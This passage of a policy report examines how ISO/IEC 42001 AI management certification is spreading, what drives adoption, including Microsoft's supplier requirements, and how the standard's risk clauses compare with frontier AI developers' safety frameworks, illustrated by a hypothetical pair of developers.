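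Accreditation bodies have firmer figures, but these cover the certifiers, not the firms they certify. *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (Gunji, 2026), a presentation by an assessor at the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC, lists how many certification bodies each accreditor had approved for ISO/IEC 42001 by March.

| Country | Accreditation body | Certification bodies approved |
|---|---|---|
| United States | ANAB, IAS and UAF | 11, 9 and 3 |
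| Turkey | TÜRKAK | 7 |
| South Korea | KAB | 6 |
| Netherlands | RvA | 3 |
| Japan | ISMS-AC | 2 |
| India | NABCB | 2 |
| Singapore | SAC | 2 |
| Australia and New Zealand | JASANZ | 2 |

These add up to 47 approvals but fewer certification bodies, because a company such as BSI can hold several. The list is incomplete. It shows Britain's UKAS as still running a pilot, although BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation the previous November. It also leaves out Canada, where the national accreditor had approved its first certifier by September 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). The numbers are still growing. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that JASANZ had doubled its total to four by September 2026.

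If only 400 organisations held certificates, that would be about nine for each approval on the March list. This is possible while most certifiers are new to the work, but a few busy ones could easily have issued more. The evidence fits a world total in the hundreds or the low thousands. It also doesn't show how certificates are distributed by country, because certifiers work across borders. Gunji's examples include a Japanese camera maker and an Australian accounting firm, both certified by BSI.

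### Why certificate counts mislead

An official total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be a less reliable measure of the standard's spread than it might seem. ISO counted 1,265,216 valid ISO 9001 certificates for 2022, 837,978 for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024. Taken literally, these figures mean that the total fell by a third in one year and rose by 76% the next. The swing results from the way ISO collects the figures rather than from any comparable change in the market for quality certificates.

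For most of the survey's history, certification bodies chose whether to report. ISO (2017) warned that the totals fluctuate with the number of certifiers taking part. In 2019, important certification bodies in Britain, Japan, the United States and four other countries did not take part, according to the consultancy Mesopartner. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two associations that Global ACI has since replaced, then made reporting compulsory. UKAS reminded its certifiers that they had until 26 October 2024 to upload their certificates to the CertSearch database. By January 2025 the database had received more than 2.5 million certificates (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). GlobalSTD credits the same database for its 2024 figures, so better reporting probably explains much of that year's jump.

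In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, the German accreditation body DAkkS tells certifiers that it will not enforce the rule, and that voluntarily publishing certificate data in the database may even be inadmissible under accreditation law. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026. ISO's first figure for ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore come from a system that has recently changed both its method and its management. A low figure may mean that some certifiers did not report, and a doubling a year later may mean that they started to.

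The survey also leaves out unaccredited certificates (IAF, *2020 ISO Survey results published*, 2021). This omission matters more for a new standard than for an old one. ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, on 24 September 2024, nine months after the standard was published, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). In Japan, the technology company NTT DATA received its certificate in November 2025 (NTT DATA, 2026), two months before ISMS-AC accredited any certifier for the standard. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland Japan, may have held accreditation from another country, but a count based on Japanese accreditation would have missed the certificate.

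Researchers cannot easily count ISO/IEC 42001 certificates themselves. Tesseract Academy, which sells audits of suppliers' certification claims, points out that CertSearch users can check a certificate if they have its number but cannot list the certificates a given certifier has issued. Nine months after BSI announced its accreditation, Tesseract Academy also downloaded UKAS's public register of accredited organisations and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001.

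Even a complete count would treat very different certificates as equal. In 2024, the 542,527 certificates for ISO 45001, the standard on safety at work, covered 941,546 sites, or about 1.7 each. For AI, the number of sites matters less than what the certificate covers at them. NTT DATA's certificate covers the development and supply of one generative AI product, so the company is answerable for something it sells to others. The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, covers its use of AI in developing software, consulting and running its internal processes, so it is answerable mainly for how its staff use AI at work.

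### A slower start than earlier standards

ISO/IEC 42001 reaches its third anniversary this month. ISO's survey began in 1993, too late to count ISO 9001 certificates at a comparable age, but early figures exist for later standards. For ISO 14001, the American share quoted earlier implies a world total of about 23,000 at the end of 2000. For information security, ISMS-AC (2026) publishes the number of certified organisations in Japan for every year since 2002. The ISO 45001 figures come from a table in CQI's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*.

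| Standard | Published | Early count | Total in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | 1987 | 46,571 after six years (whole ISO 9000 family) | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | 1996 | About 23,000 after four years | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2005 | 2,646 after two to three years, in Japan alone | 96,709 |
| ISO 45001 | 2018 | 190,481 after two to three years | 542,527 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Unsourced claims of fewer than 400 or 500 | Not counted |

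Poor data can't explain a gap this wide. Even if the true number of AI certificates were 4,000, ten times Aventra's figure, it would be only about a sixth of the ISO 14001 total at the end of 2000, when that standard was one year older than ISO/IEC 42001 is now.

However, all the earlier standards had a head start. Thousands of British firms held certificates to BS 5750 before ISO 9001 appeared. Japan's information-security scheme was three years old and had certified close to a thousand organisations, if not more, when ISO/IEC 27001 arrived. Many of the firms that certified to ISO 45001 were switching from OHSAS 18001, the older British standard it replaced. Firms had no earlier AI certificate to convert to ISO/IEC 42001, and certifiers first had to learn about AI.

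It may be fairer to compare the AI standard with the early years of the Japanese scheme, which had 144 certified organisations at the end of its first fiscal year, 423 after the second and 852 after the third. Japan alone had more certified organisations after two years than Aventra claims for the AI standard worldwide after almost three. The scheme took about another 20 years to reach 8,470. ISMS-AC lists access to tenders that only certified firms can enter among the benefits of an information-security certificate, but its slides do not list this benefit for the AI certificate.

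### Who gets certified

Gunji gives 13 examples of certified organisations. Four are large IT services companies (NTT DATA, Cognizant, Infosys and Samsung SDS), three make physical products such as cameras, appliances and robots, two are smaller software firms, and one is KPMG's Australian business. The other three, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, sell access to AI models through their cloud services. Five of the 13 are American, three Japanese and two South Korean. A seminar speaker will prefer famous examples, so these proportions may not hold for all certificate holders, but company announcements point to a similar mix.

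Most of these organisations build products on AI, install it for clients or use it in their own work. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for all three roles, which is one reason certificate holders are so varied. A few frontier developers have certificates too, but too few such companies exist to make up much of the total.

For consulting firms, certification is partly training and advertising for a service they sell, a motive that the diffusion studies did not cover. KPMG Canada (2026) said that certification gave it "first-hand experience" for supporting clients as they expand their use of AI. Such a firm would pay for certification even if no customer required it, and it would gain if its clients decided they needed certificates too. BCG, KPMG and the Singapore consultancy that BSI certified in April are all early adopters, so part of the early growth may come from firms that hope to profit as certification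 spreads.

Government bodies are also among the early certificate holders. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) describes the certification of the lower house of Bahrain's parliament, which has no foreign buyers. BSI's first Saudi client for the standard was the national standards body, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). A standards body has professional reasons to adopt a standard, and these cases fit the normative explanation better than buyer pressure.

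In many of the announcements, firms claim to be the first certified in a country or in the oil and gas sector, or among the first in professional services. The publicity from certifying early shrinks as more firms do the same. If publicity is a common motive, some of today's holders may let their certificates lapse.

### Microsoft's rules for its suppliers

The clearest case of buyer pressure is at Microsoft, which runs a compliance programme for suppliers around the world. Each supplier's status is either green or red, and Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new work for those with red status.

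In September 2024, the programme began requiring ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from suppliers whose AI systems had sensitive uses, according to Lippert, a director at Schellman, which sells the certificates. The rule took effect one day before ANAB accredited Schellman as its first certifier for the standard, so suppliers had very few accredited auditors to choose from at first.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) still included the requirement in April 2025. Its examples of sensitive uses included credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis, the control of equipment, and systems that could generate election propaganda. Suppliers of other AI systems also had to provide independent assurance, but they could choose an assessor to check them against Microsoft's own requirements. To rely on certificates alone, they needed ISO/IEC 42001 for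 AI, ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy.

Microsoft dropped the compulsory certificate the next year. Under its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier of AI systems can choose between an independent assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's requirements and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The guide no longer mentions sensitive uses. Suppliers also no longer need the other two certificates alongside ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy the AI section.

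This changes the supplier's calculation. Under the earlier inequality, a firm certifies if the profit it would otherwise lose is greater than the cost. Where the buyer accepts an alternative, the supplier can keep the contract either way, so only the difference in cost matters. Let c be the cost of the certificate, a the cost of the assessments it would replace, and v the extra profit it brings from other customers. The supplier certifies if

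v > c − a

Suppose a small software company earns $1 million a year from Microsoft. Over three years it would pay $80,000 for a certificate or $50,000 for yearly assessments. When the certificate was compulsory, the company would have bought it. Now it will do so only if the certificate brings in more than $30,000 of profit from other customers. A supplier with no duty to get an assessment would need $80,000, so Microsoft's demand still makes certification more likely but no longer guarantees it.

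A buyer can also check what a certificate covers, as Microsoft does with software suppliers. If a contract requires ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate must cover the service Microsoft is buying, and Microsoft tells suppliers in its guide not to send one for a data centre instead. The guide has no equally explicit rule about the scope of an AI certificate. None of the sensitive uses listed in 2025 concerned catastrophic misuse, such as help with making weapons, which fits the expectation that buyers ask mainly about harms that could affect them or their customers.

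### Other buyers and export markets

No survey of buyers comparable to the 1991 survey of large European firms exists yet for ISO/IEC 42001. The nearest is a general survey of standards users from 2025, with 861 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized firms and European organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* lists quality and safety as the main reasons for adopting standards, and suppliers' requirements among the reasons for using them day to day. It does not cover AI certificates specifically.

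The rest of the evidence comes from sellers describing their buyers. Aventra is the most direct. In a press release, it says that corporate purchasing, legal and risk departments delay software sales for months while they examine a supplier, and it promises that certification lets customers skip those reviews. It also says the certificate helps Asian companies enter "tightly governed international markets". This is nearly the same export motive as with the earlier standards, but it is one company's advertising, and Aventra names no customer that has waived a review. CEPA, an American think tank, likewise describes the certificate as reassurance for nervous corporate customers. Synthesia, a London video company quoted in the same article, gives a more internal reason, saying that standards provided a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

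A certificate that shortens a customer's review is worth less to a supplier than one it needs in order to sell at all. If a review costs the supplier $10,000 in staff time and delay, and certification costs $80,000, the supplier needs eight such customers to break even. Certification therefore favours companies that sell the same software to many large customers, which may be why so many known holders are of this type. A firm with two or three big clients would do better to answer their questions individually.

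Exporters also need foreign buyers to recognise their certificates, and the networks that made older certificates useful across borders are still incomplete for AI. Asian and Pacific accreditors decided in July 2024 to extend their mutual recognition agreement to ISO/IEC 42001, which would let a certificate accredited in one member country be recognised in the others. As of June 2026, Japan's ISMS-AC was still preparing to sign. Until it does, a Japanese exporter may be better off with a certifier accredited in the Netherlands or the United States, if its buyers check accreditation at all.

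### Testing the predictions

Research on ISO/IEC 42001 has dealt mainly with its benefits. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites work by Ranjbar and colleagues in clinical settings and by Mazzinghy and colleagues in logistics, which reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. The Ranjbar paper dates from 2024, within about a year of the standard's publication, so it can't have followed certified organisations for long. Neither paper covers why some organisations certify before others.

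Researchers cannot run cross-country tests until reliable certificate totals are available. Repeating the trade regressions would require several years of certificate counts for each country and each of its export markets. Testing Delmas's finding that credible government commitment mattered most at the beginning would also require reliable totals. The number of approved certifiers is no substitute, because Turkey has seven, which would make it look like a larger market than Japan, and a certifier approved in one country may do most of its work in another.

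Predictions about individual firms are easier to check. Delmas's results suggested that firms with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates would be among the first to adopt the AI standard. Aventra already had one, and so did the financial services company IQ-EQ (2025), for which ISO/IEC 42001 was the third ISO certificate. But these two examples are weak evidence, because companies that sell software or handle clients' money often have a security certificate. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without ISO/IEC 27001 in December 2023 to see whether those with it were quicker to add ISO/IEC 42001.

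Microsoft's policy changes offer the best opportunity to test the effect of buyer pressure. Suppliers of AI for sensitive uses had to be certified from September 2024 until March 2026, when the 2026 guide appeared, while suppliers of other AI systems had alternatives throughout. If the rule worked, certificates should have become more common in the first group than in the second during those 18 months, and the difference should have stopped growing afterwards. Microsoft publishes a list of the suppliers that process its customers' personal data as subcontractors, and a researcher could ask each one when it was certified and what its AI systems were for. The comparison would be fairly convincing because both groups sell to the same buyer and face the same general enthusiasm for AI governance. The researcher could also ask whether the certified suppliers now require certificates from their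 own suppliers, as Corbett's account of ISO 9000 would predict.

The first renewals will provide another test in 2027, when certificates issued in 2024 normally expire. Companies whose customers require the certificate will probably renew it, while those that wanted the publicity of being first have much less reason to pay again.

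## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires, compared with frontier safety frameworks

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an Indian edition identical to ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 4 to 10, which bind every certified organisation, fill only 12 of its 52 numbered pages, and most of the rest is annexes. Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures an organisation can use to change a risk, and Annex B gives advice on applying them. Annexes C and D contain background on possible objectives, sources of risk and related standards.

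### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4 requires an organisation to assess its circumstances, including the purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and its own role in relation to them, such as developer, provider or customer. It must also decide which outsiders' requirements the management system will address. Climate change is the only issue that clause 4 names for every organisation to consider, and the organisation need only determine whether it is relevant.

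The scope a company chooses affects who has to answer to the auditors. If the management system covers only part of a company, clause 3 defines "top management" as the people who run that part. A developer could certify only the division that sells its chatbot to businesses. The leadership requirements of clause 5, such as adopting an AI policy and providing resources, would then apply to the heads of that division, even if the chief executive decides which models to train and when to release them.

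Clause 6 contains most of the requirements specific to AI. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1). In its risk assessment (6.1.2), it identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates how each would affect the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, how likely it is. It then compares the level of risk with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. It must design the method so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results.

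Risk treatment (clause 6.1.3) is ISO's term for doing something about a risk. The organisation chooses its options, works out which controls they need, checks those controls against Annex A for omissions, and writes a plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining (residual) risk.

Clauses 7 to 10 mostly follow the pattern common to management-system standards. For AI, clause 8 also requires the organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are expected, and to check that its risk treatments work.

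### The AI system impact assessment

A risk assessment based on a firm's own objectives could miss harm to outsiders. For example, if a developer aims only for accurate answers and reliable service, a stranger's misuse of its model may not interfere with those objectives. Clause 6.1.4 addresses this by requiring a separate AI system impact assessment. The firm must determine what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and must consider the findings in its risk assessment. Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact, but clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 contain no such limit.

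ISO/IEC published guidance on these assessments in May 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005. It is advice, so an auditor cannot record a nonconformity against it. The final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated that January, lists a firm's appetite for risk among the factors that can shape the assessment process. It also allows a short screening step so that only "high-risk" systems get a full assessment, and the firm decides what counts as high-risk. The published edition has a clause on setting thresholds, but the clause's heading refers to sensitive uses, restricted uses and scales of impact, not to a model's capabilities.

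The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse could matter to a frontier developer. It covers unintended uses that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The definition comes from an older ISO/IEC guide on product safety, and the examples of users are elderly people, children and people with disabilities. It fits a product like a ladder, whose maker should expect someone to stand on the top rung. It less clearly covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help. The developer could argue that it did not design the chatbot for terrorists, and an auditor could reply that a chatbot for the general public is designed for everyone, including a few people with bad intentions. It is even harder to count someone who steals the model's weights as an intended user.

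ISO/IEC 42001 does not define foreseeable misuse, and Annex B recommends a broader analysis of how "actors can misuse AI systems". The text therefore gives some support both to an auditor who wants a developer to assess misuse for biological weapons and to a developer that prefers not to.

### The 38 controls

Annex A arranges its controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
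| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, fitting it to other policies and reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles and giving people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Recording the data, tools, computing power and people behind a system |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals and society and keeping the results |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Objectives, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents and logs |
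| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquiring data, checking its quality, tracing its origin and preparing it |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Informing users, receiving reports of harm and communicating incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Using AI responsibly and as intended |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Dividing responsibility among suppliers, partners and customers |

About two-thirds of the controls require the organisation to document something, but very few specify what the document must contain. Under A.6.2.4, for example, a developer must define how it will test a system and the criteria for using the tests, but the control does not specify what the tests must cover or set a pass mark.

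No single control is compulsory. In its statement of applicability, the organisation must justify each control it includes or leaves out, and it can exclude a control because its own risk assessment found no need for it. This is sensible for a law firm that only uses a purchased chatbot and has no training data to manage. A frontier developer would have trouble persuading an auditor that it didn't need to test its models, but it could keep the testing control and choose undemanding tests.

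The advice in Annex B is easier to ignore, because the organisation does not have to justify leaving any of it out. Several of the points closest to frontier risk, including model theft and release criteria, appear only in that annex.

A firm can also add its own controls, such as a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. According to a note in clause 3, the statement of applicability must reflect every risk the firm has identified and the measures it has taken. A buyer who obtained a developer's statement could therefore see whether the developer had identified biological weapons as a risk.

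### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under clause 6.1.1, the organisation writes its own risk criteria, which determine the outcome of the steps that follow. The standard sets no maximum level of risk. One note to the clause refers to the amount of risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain", and another lets it adopt a view of risk that suits its context.

Regulators in some older industries do set limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An airline could not pass an inspection with a looser limit in its own procedures.

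ISO/IEC 42001 places some limits on an organisation's choice of risk criteria. The organisation's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a legal limit or a promise in a contract would bind it. Clause 6.1.2 requires risk assessments to be comparable, so the organisation cannot invent a new criterion for each one. A manager must also approve the residual risk. These rules make a criterion consistent and give someone responsibility for it, but they still allow the organisation to accept a very high level of risk.

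Frontier developers also choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks, but they publish the frameworks, so outsiders can compare thresholds across developers and object when a developer weakens its own. A certified firm can keep its risk criteria confidential.

### Nine practices compared

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) examines the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares nine frontier-risk practices with ISO/IEC 42001. "Requires" means an organisation could not be certified without the practice. "Permits" means the standard accommodates the practice, so an organisation could adopt it and have it audited. "Silent" means neither the requirements nor the guidance covers it.

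| Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause or control |
|---|---|---|
| Named catastrophic threats | Permits | 6.1.2, 6.1.4, B.5.5 |
| Capability thresholds | Permits, and requires risk criteria of some kind | 6.1.1 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Permits | A.6.2.4, B.6.2.4 |
| Protection of model weights | Permits, with theft mentioned in the guidance | B.6.2.3, B.6.2.6 |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Permits, and requires a treatment plan | 6.1.3, 8.3 |
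| Conditions for halting | Permits conditions for release, silent on halting training | A.6.2.5, B.6.2.5 |
| Assessment of internal use before release | Requires an impact assessment if internal use is in scope, but not by a fixed date | 4.3, 6.1.4, 8.4 |
| Outside evaluation of models | Silent, though the guidance suggests consulting experts | B.5.4 |
| Publication | Permits | 5.2, 6.1.4, 7.4 |

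Frontier safety frameworks usually start from a fixed list of dangers, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. ISO/IEC 42001 instead contains a procedure for finding risks. Annex B's examples of harm to society include election misinformation, biased criminal justice and accidents with self-driving cars, but not biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. A developer who follows the procedure might find a danger nobody had thought of, but can also omit a well-known one.

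A capability threshold is one way to write a risk criterion. A developer could state under clause 6.1.1 that a model is unacceptable without further safeguards once it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could equally write criteria that refer only to error rates and customer complaints.

Dangerous-capability tests look for skills that developers did not intend a model to have, whereas engineering tests usually confirm that a system works as designed. If testers don't try hard enough, they can miss such a skill and make the model seem safer than it is. Google's framework therefore has testers equip a model with extra software, to get closer to what outsiders could build with it. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends a plan for evaluating a system's risks to people and societies, which could include dangerous-capability tests, but it gives no advice on how hard testers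 should try to bring out hidden capabilities.

On model weights, the guidance says an organisation should identify security threats specific to AI, and gives "model stealing" as an example. Security researchers often use this term both for copying the model file and for rebuilding a model from its answers. The guidance does not specify how strong the protection should be or which attackers it should withstand. Annex D suggests ISO/IEC 27001 for organisations that want to manage security as thoroughly as they manage AI, but they can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without it.

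Anthropic's framework specified in advance the deployment and security safeguards for each capability threshold. Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, a firm can choose its safeguards after seeing the test results, when it also knows what each would cost in lost or delayed sales.

Meta's framework tied levels of risk to three possible outcomes: stopping development, withholding the model or releasing it. The nearest equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 is control A.6.2.5, under which a firm ensures that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The firm decides which requirements are appropriate. If a system fails its tests, Annex B advises the firm to reconsider or manage the shortcomings in the system's intended use, its performance requirements and how the firm deals with its effects. The firm could therefore withhold the system or relax the requirement. The standard has no provision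 for stopping a training run because the model is becoming too capable.

Internal use is where ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to requiring a frontier-risk practice. A developer may use a new model to write code or do research before any customer sees it, and Ziosi and colleagues note that such use can create severe risks. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it, and the impact assessment must cover the consequences of development and use. An auditor could reasonably treat a much more capable model as a significant change that calls for a new assessment. But a developer can keep internal use out of the audit by certifying only the products it sells.

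Outside evaluation under the frameworks also has problems. An ISO auditor is an outsider, but examines the management system and is not required to test models. The frameworks variously mention expert feedback, third-party evaluations and third-party stress tests, and they differ on when a developer must arrange them. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues report little agreement on how to conduct such evaluations or how much access to give the evaluators. They cite research in which tests based only on a model's outputs failed to detect risks. Some early AI audits they describe were arranged much like the ones that produced false reports in Gujarat. The developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and may have been able to block publication of bad results.

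A certified organisation makes its policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", can choose to share its impact assessments, and decides what to communicate and to whom. Framework publishers also have discretion, and some reserve the right to redact or summarise information about their models, but outsiders can at least read the rules in a published framework.

### One dangerous model at two firms

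Suppose two invented developers, Calder and Rowan, are seeking certification for "development and provision of general-purpose AI models". Each has just trained a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. In both firms' tests, volunteers without specialist training solve 60% of a set of planning tasks with the model and 20% without it. Each firm expects that, even with the best safeguards it could find, releasing its model would create a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or an average of 20 deaths a year.

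| Step | Calder | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criterion (6.1.1) | Unacceptable above a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of mass death | Unacceptable above a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of mass death |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | 200 times over its limit | A fifth of its limit |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Records biological weapons as foreseeable misuse | Records the same |
| Treatment (6.1.3) | Finds no sufficient safeguard, withholds the model and halts training of its successor | Adds filters and checks on customers, then releases the model |
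| Residual risk (6.1.3) | Managers accept the small risk of keeping the model in storage | Managers accept a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an attack |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Confirms that staff followed the criterion | Confirms the same |

Both firms could pass the audit. Each set criteria, applied them consistently, assessed the consequences for society, documented its reasoning and obtained approval from the right managers. Rowan's limit is a thousand times looser than Calder's, but the standard contains no requirement that the auditor could cite against it.

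An auditor could also ask where Rowan's estimate of 1 in 5,000 came from, because clause 6.1.2 requires a method designed to give valid results. If the firm had guessed, the auditor might record a nonconformity. Rowan could fix that by consulting experts and recording their estimates, and then accept the same risk. A law against releasing such a model would constrain Rowan more, because it has committed itself to meeting applicable requirements.

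Suppose next that Calder gives in to commercial pressure and releases its model without changing its criterion. Its residual risk is now the same as Rowan's, but Calder has broken its own rule, so the auditor can record a major nonconformity. Calder could lose its certificate for doing what Rowan did, because its criterion was stricter. A developer that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to write a loose criterion. If it had to publish the criterion, customers and critics might press for a stricter one, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require publication.

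A firm that never considered biological weapons would be in a weaker position than Rowan, since an auditor could ask why it had overlooked a misuse that frontier developers have publicly warned about. So the standard may well make a developer consider the risk and record its decision, though it does not determine that decision.

### Where frameworks and risk-management standards diverge

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi and colleagues compared the five frameworks mainly with ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They set ISO/IEC 42001 aside because it concerns how an organisation runs its processes as a whole. Their findings are still relevant to that standard because its clause 6.1.1 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance.

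Frameworks and standards follow roughly the same sequence: someone takes responsibility, analyses the risk, compares it with a limit and acts on the result. The frameworks were ahead of the standards in measures specific to frontier AI, such as releasing a model in stages or filtering out requests for dangerous help. Some were also efficient in deciding what needed deeper assessment. Microsoft, for instance, first checked for early signs of a dangerous capability and assessed it further only if it found them. Developers can also revise a framework whenever they like, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. That speed is useful when models are improving rapidly, but it also lets a developer quickly weaken a rule.

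The standards were stronger on the reasoning that connects a test result to a decision. In risk management, risk levels normally combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Most of the frameworks' thresholds describe what a model can do and only imply the link to actual harm. Suppose one model reaches a developer's fourth level for biological weapons and another reaches its fourth level for automating AI research. The framework may not show whether the two are equally dangerous. Developers also rarely explained why they chose a particular threshold. Anthropic was among the most explicit, with levels loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

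This criticism is fair, but capability thresholds have the practical advantage that a developer can measure whether its model helps volunteers complete a task. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an attack that has never happened, so the figure of 1 in 5,000 in the example would be largely a matter of judgement. A firm that converts its test results into such figures may only be making a guess look precise, and it can also adjust the guess until it falls below the limit.

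*Open Problems*, published six months later, examines where risk management has trouble with frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues write that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. They contrast these with general-purpose systems, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks. The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. General-purpose systems are difficult to cover under ISO/IEC 42001 because its risk planning depends on the "domain and application context" and the intended use. Unlike a tool for screening loan applications, a general-purpose model has as many contexts as its users can find, and other companies may adapt it for purposes its developer never considered.

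*Open Problems* also examines marginal risk, the additional danger a model creates compared with some baseline. The baseline might be the internet, the developer's previous model or a competitor's. Let d be the largest increase a developer accepts with each release. If every release becomes part of the next baseline, then after n releases

total increase ≤ n × d

Suppose d is a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After ten releases, the chance could be a percentage point higher, even though no single decision exceeded the limit. It could rise faster if several developers used one another's models as baselines.

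ISO/IEC 42001 allows a criterion based on marginal risk, so a certified developer could drift in this way without a nonconformity. The requirement for comparable assessments would help somewhat if the firm also recorded total risk each time, because its managers could then see the increase. If it recorded only marginal risk, each assessment would look much like the last.

### What the standard adds to a framework

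The best argument for certifying a frontier developer is that a framework is a set of promises, and ISO/IEC 42001 provides much of what a company needs to keep them. Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks described the resources for risk management vaguely or not at all, and that developers rarely explained how they would put safeguards into practice or how they compare evidence with thresholds. Companies may do all this internally, but the frameworks do not commit them to it. The standard requires a developer to provide the resources, assign the duties, keep the records and check whether its treatment of a risk worked.

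A framework might require new tests whenever a model becomes notably more capable. If a release date moves forward and the testing team doesn't repeat the tests because it assumes that last month's results still apply, the omission may go unnoticed without a management system. Under clause 9.2, an internal auditor should find it. Clause 10.2 then requires the developer to correct it, find out why it happened and look for other models with the same problem. The developer might discover that its release checklist has no entry for repeat tests and that two earlier models were also released without them.

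The internal audit must also check whether the developer follows its "own requirements for its AI management system". If a developer makes its safety framework part of the system, internal auditors must check every voluntary commitment in the framework, and an outside certification body can sample them. Auditors have no reason to examine a framework that the developer has kept outside the system's scope.

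Some of the controls would help even a developer with a good framework. A.3.3 calls for a way to report concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity, powers to investigate and protection from reprisals. An engineer who believed managers had ignored a worrying test result could use this process to report it. A.8.3 gives outsiders a way to report harm, and A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues found no explicit provision for incident reporting in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, so ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than either on this point.

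A framework can in turn supply what the standard leaves open. Its thresholds can be the risk criteria of clause 6.1.1, its list of threats can go into the risk assessment, and its safeguards can become additional controls in the statement of applicability. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that combining the structure of risk-management standards with the specific measures in frameworks is promising. ISO/IEC 42001 already permits this, so a developer would not have to wait for a new edition.

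Defenders of the standard can also say that it is flexible by design, because ISO wants its management-system standards to suit organisations of every kind. This justifies leaving a rule about biological weapons out of a general standard, but it gives a buyer no reason to assume that a frontier developer's certificate covers such a rule.

### Good procedures with weak thresholds

How much the combination helps depends on the quality of the thresholds. Let t be the share of dangerous models that a developer's thresholds would catch if staff always followed them, and f the share of cases in which they do. Then

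share of dangerous models stopped = t × f

Suppose an AI management system raises f from 70% to 95%. If the thresholds are good enough to catch 90% of dangerous models, the share of dangerous models stopped rises from 63% to about 86%. If they catch only 20%, it rises from 14% to 19%. The same improvement in procedure has between four and five times the effect with the better thresholds, and it has no effect if the thresholds catch nothing.

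An increase to 95% is also optimistic. Evidence from factories suggests that certification can help firms follow procedures, but some certified firms neglect their systems between audits, and auditors do not always report what they find.

The standard might improve weak thresholds over time. Top management must review whether the system remains suitable, adequate and effective, and the organisation must keep improving it. A conscientious reviewer could use these requirements to argue for a stricter limit. Managers who must sign off on a 1 in 5,000 chance of mass death may also hesitate more than managers who never see the figure. And the records would let an investigator later establish what the company knew, although lawyers may advise the company to write less down for that reason.

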